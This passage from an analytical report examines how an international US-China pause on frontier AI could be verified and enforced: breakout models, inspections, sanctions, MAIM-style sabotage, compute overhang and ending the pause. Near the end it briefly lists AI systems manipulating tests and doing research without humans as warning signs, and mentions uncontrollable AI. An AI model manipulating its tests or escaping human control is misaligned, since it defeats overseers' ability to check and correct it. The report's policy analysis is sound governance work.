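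"Deterred" also has a narrow meaning in the model, which is that cheating brings no net gain on average. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring from the first day, and the burden on each country would be over three times what it gains from the pause. A government that regards a single successful breakout as a catastrophe would not be satisfied with Gan's minimum.

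Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. Gan treats being overtaken at the frozen frontier as a decisive loss. But in the same example, a leader that waits out the full three years while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, because its research is much faster once it restarts. Being overtaken is decisive only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead.

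Gan also assumes that the follower cheats with its whole national research programme. Under Gan's equations, if inspections confined a secret project to a tenth of the country's chips, its catch-up time at month 24 would be almost 11 months instead of 5.74. Finding and guarding chips therefore allows more time to respond to a secret project, as well as making its discovery more likely.

Plan A's pause would last five years, longer than any case in the table. Extending Gan's equations to the end of that pause gives a catch-up time of just over one month. Monitoring would have to cost about a sixth as much as in the basic example, and the other side would have to restart immediately. These requirements don't rule out a five-year pause, but the terms agreed at the start would probably be too weak by the end. The parties would need to plan for faster detection each year, or slow the growth in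 compute that causes the problem.

### From an inquiry to sanctions

The mildest response to a suspected violation is to ask about it. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the suspected government would have to acknowledge an inquiry within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nothing similar exists for AI, although in September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Such a system could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not by itself oblige either to answer questions about a suspicious building.

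If the answer is unconvincing, the next step is an inspection, and the draft gives inspectors access within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A day is too short to remove thousands of chips unnoticed, but the country could delete the records of what they were doing. A bigger weakness is that the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Denying the suspected country a vote would fix this, if both governments were willing to accept that. Under the draft, the suspected country would also have to approve the inspectors.

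After confirming a violation, the council could demand closer monitoring or make the offender give up AI hardware. Supplier countries could also stop selling it chips. That would keep a breakout from growing, but the offender could still use the chips it already had. A chip cutoff would also hurt China far more than the United States, which doesn't depend on Chinese AI chips.

Economic sanctions take even longer. The United Nations imposed them on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, and North Korea kept building weapons. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, but that followed years of pressure. An AI breakout might succeed in months. The United States and China can also veto any Security Council sanctions against themselves.

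### Resuming development

If one country breaks out of the pause, the other could respond by restarting its own development, which is the response Gan's model relies on. Restarting needs nobody else's permission and can take away most of the cheat's advantage, but it also ends the pause and brings back the race that both countries wanted to avoid.

The threat to restart works only if the cheating country believes it. In the basic example, a country that restarts gets a payoff of 1.0 and one that waits gets 0.6, so restarting is clearly better. Gan then tries much higher risks, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. The leader would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower.

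Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to race in response to a violation becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the basic monitoring cost, cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. A government that is terrified of superintelligence may therefore have trouble convincing a rival that it would race to build it. This is one reason to look for a response that stops the violator's project without starting another project.

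### Sabotage and force

Scher and colleagues' draft allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including countries that never signed. Governments could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to publish what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and they could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other signatories would promise not to retaliate.

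The draft cites attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer virus to destroy many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A promise by either the United States or China to accept an air strike on its own data centres would be hard to believe, even if it had signed an agreement to do so. Force is a more plausible threat against a smaller country outside the agreement than against the two countries that matter most.

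Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would build a system of deterrence on such threats. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems about to give its owner overwhelming power, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists the likely methods as cyberattacks on data centres and, in extreme cases, physical strikes on chips and their power supply.

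MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that helped prevent direct war between the superpowers during the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that, unlike nuclear retaliation, a MAIM attack comes before the rival succeeds and can deter even if nobody knows who carried it out. They think such attacks are feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, AI companies have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

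### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

Many critics doubt that a government would know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines, the actions that would trigger sabotage, are unclear and impossible to monitor.

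Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is one clear enough red line, which is AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. That comparison isn't very reassuring, because everyone notices a blackout, whereas a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its AI systems are doing.

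A rival's ability to respond also depends on how fast AI advances. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. If they are right, a rival that noticed the research starting would have time to respond.

It is also uncertain how much sabotage would achieve. Destroying a data centre leaves the researchers' knowledge and any copies of the weights elsewhere intact. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a further objection from RAND researchers, that a country loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it might as well carry on. The reply is that defending a project against sabotage costs money and slows it down, and that a country which ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions. This is a fair case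 that threats would delay a determined rival, though MAIM's supporters hope for more than that.

The most serious danger is escalation. A government could attack too early because of poor intelligence, and its rival could retaliate against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. They are right that MAIM doesn't create the underlying conflict, but threats of sabotage give each side a reason to hide its best work, which makes detection harder and mistakes more likely.

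The threat looks more useful as a backstop to a pause than as a replacement for one. A pause provides inspectors and a red line, both of which MAIM lacks. The red line is the training limit, and any run above it is a violation. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to verified agreements, because wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt that nobody can enforce.

Other researchers would rather make a breakout less rewarding. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, which would weaken the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In Gan's terms, both proposals lower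 the payoff of 3.2 that a successful cheater receives. They are also in tension with MAIM, which depends on each side's AI projects staying vulnerable. Resilience offers little protection against an AI system that nobody can control.

### Compute overhang

Even if nobody violates a pause, ending it poses a problem because of compute overhang, the computing power that accumulates during the pause and allows faster progress when development resumes. If compute doubles every six months, it doubles four times in a two-year pause, to 16 times the original amount. A training run that would have taken 80 days on all the original chips would then take five days on the new total. After five years the multiple would be 1,024, although chip production seems unlikely to grow that fast for so long.

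Researchers can't use extra chips perfectly, so Gan assumes that 16 times the compute makes research only four times as fast. A stretch of progress that would have taken 18 months before the pause takes 6.5 months after it. The two-year pause therefore delays the end of that stretch by only 12.5 months, and leaves much less time to notice problems along the way.

This assumes that companies keep buying chips they can't use to train better models. Some would cancel orders, but others would want more chips to serve customers with existing models. Governments that want to limit the overhang can restrict the chips, their use, or how quickly development resumes.

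| Remedy | Compute available for new training when a two-year pause ends | Compute available if the agreement collapses then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times the original | 16 times |
| Stop making AI chips | The original amount | The original amount |
| Hold chip output at its starting rate | 3.8 times | 3.8 times |
| Release compute gradually | The original amount at first, then more | 16 times |
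| Restart in monitored steps | Only what the current ceiling allows | 16 times |

A cap on chip production is the only one of these measures that still works if the agreement collapses. It also slows Gan's clock during the pause, since a cheater gains fewer extra chips. The drawback is that the public goes without much of the extra computing power that could have run existing models. Even if production were frozen at its starting rate, the total would nearly quadruple in two years, because the industry already produces so much.

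Gradual release lets people use the new chips for permitted work while inspectors keep most of those chips out of training. Developers might begin with a sixteenth of the total and double their share every six months, which would spread the surge over another two years. But inspections would have to continue throughout, and a government that expelled the inspectors could use all its chips for training at once.

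To address that danger, Plan A would have the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither could defend its chips there, so each would destroy them if the deal broke down, and both would be left with smaller stocks of chips agreed in advance. The idea is clever, but it requires both governments to put enormous investments within easy reach of a rival, and Mongolia and Canada to agree to host them.

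Scher and colleagues mention a less dramatic option, in which both countries install switches that let either permanently shut down the other's clusters. This would remove the overhang quickly in a crisis, but it would carry the same risks of error and abuse as any remote shutdown.

Raising the training limit in monitored steps is the most direct way to manage the restart. If governments started with a limit of 10^24 FLOP and tripled it each time, five steps would take it past 10^26. With six months for testing after each step, the restart would last two and a half years. Developers could stop when problems first appeared, having gone only a little beyond what they understood. The best arrangement would probably combine these steps with a cap on chip production, which would limit the damage if the restart became disorderly.

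*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes warning signs that could govern each step. They include a rapid rise in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing power. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants rivals to agree beforehand which development work they would slow or stop when the signs appear. Deciding this in advance matters because a company or country that is ahead will always find reasons to dismiss a warning.

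### Who decides that a pause is over

The pause in Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date. A technical body could adjust the limits unless the Executive Council vetoed the change, but more fundamental changes would need the council's consensus. All member countries could attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, which the council could ignore. The United States and China would therefore decide for all member countries, and either could keep the pause going alone.

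A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and remain open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms discourage a casual exit, but a government determined to resume development might break the agreement instead, because it would lose the chips it needed if it left legally.

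A fixed end date would avoid this deadlock and make cheating pointless in the last months, when a secret project could not catch up before the restart. But safety research might not be finished by then. The two governments could instead review the pause on set dates and continue it only if both agreed. They would then have to justify the pause regularly, and either could end it by refusing to renew.

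Scher and colleagues want years of success in alignment research and a consensus among experts before a pause ends. But researchers can build a record of success only on models they are allowed to train, and methods that work on those may fail on more capable ones. Extending the pause can't entirely remove this problem, which is another argument for lifting it in small steps.

Experts may also never reach a consensus. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of researchers at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Governments would have to decide how far that share must fall before the pause ends, and whether to count experts who work for companies that want to resume development. An independent panel could publish its estimate of the remaining risk, with dissents, before governments decide, which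 would at least make it harder for them to describe a political bargain as a scientific finding.

Ending a pause too early could waste the whole effort. Companies would resume with more compute and perhaps an unjustified belief that alignment was solved, and voters who had made sacrifices for one pause might refuse to do so again. If the pause was working, pressure to end it would grow each year, because there would be no disasters to remind people why they wanted it.

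The case for continuing a pause also weakens if most of the benefit comes early. In Gan's example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% with no pause, 27% after a one-year mutual pause, 7% after two years and 2.3% after three. A fourth year lowers it only to 1.5%. These figures assume that safety research works steadily and that the first country to reach the most advanced AI can remove the danger from the other country's AI. Without the second assumption, a two-year pause leaves the risk at 79%, so the example doesn't establish how long a pause should be.

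A pause that never ended would give up any benefits of safe advanced AI and leave two governments in charge of the world's computing power indefinitely. It might also be impossible to sustain. One of Plan A's authors estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. At a constant yearly risk, that implies about an 82% chance within 25 years, the minimum length that some supporters of a full shutdown want. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may eventually have to choose between the risk of a secret project succeeding and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.
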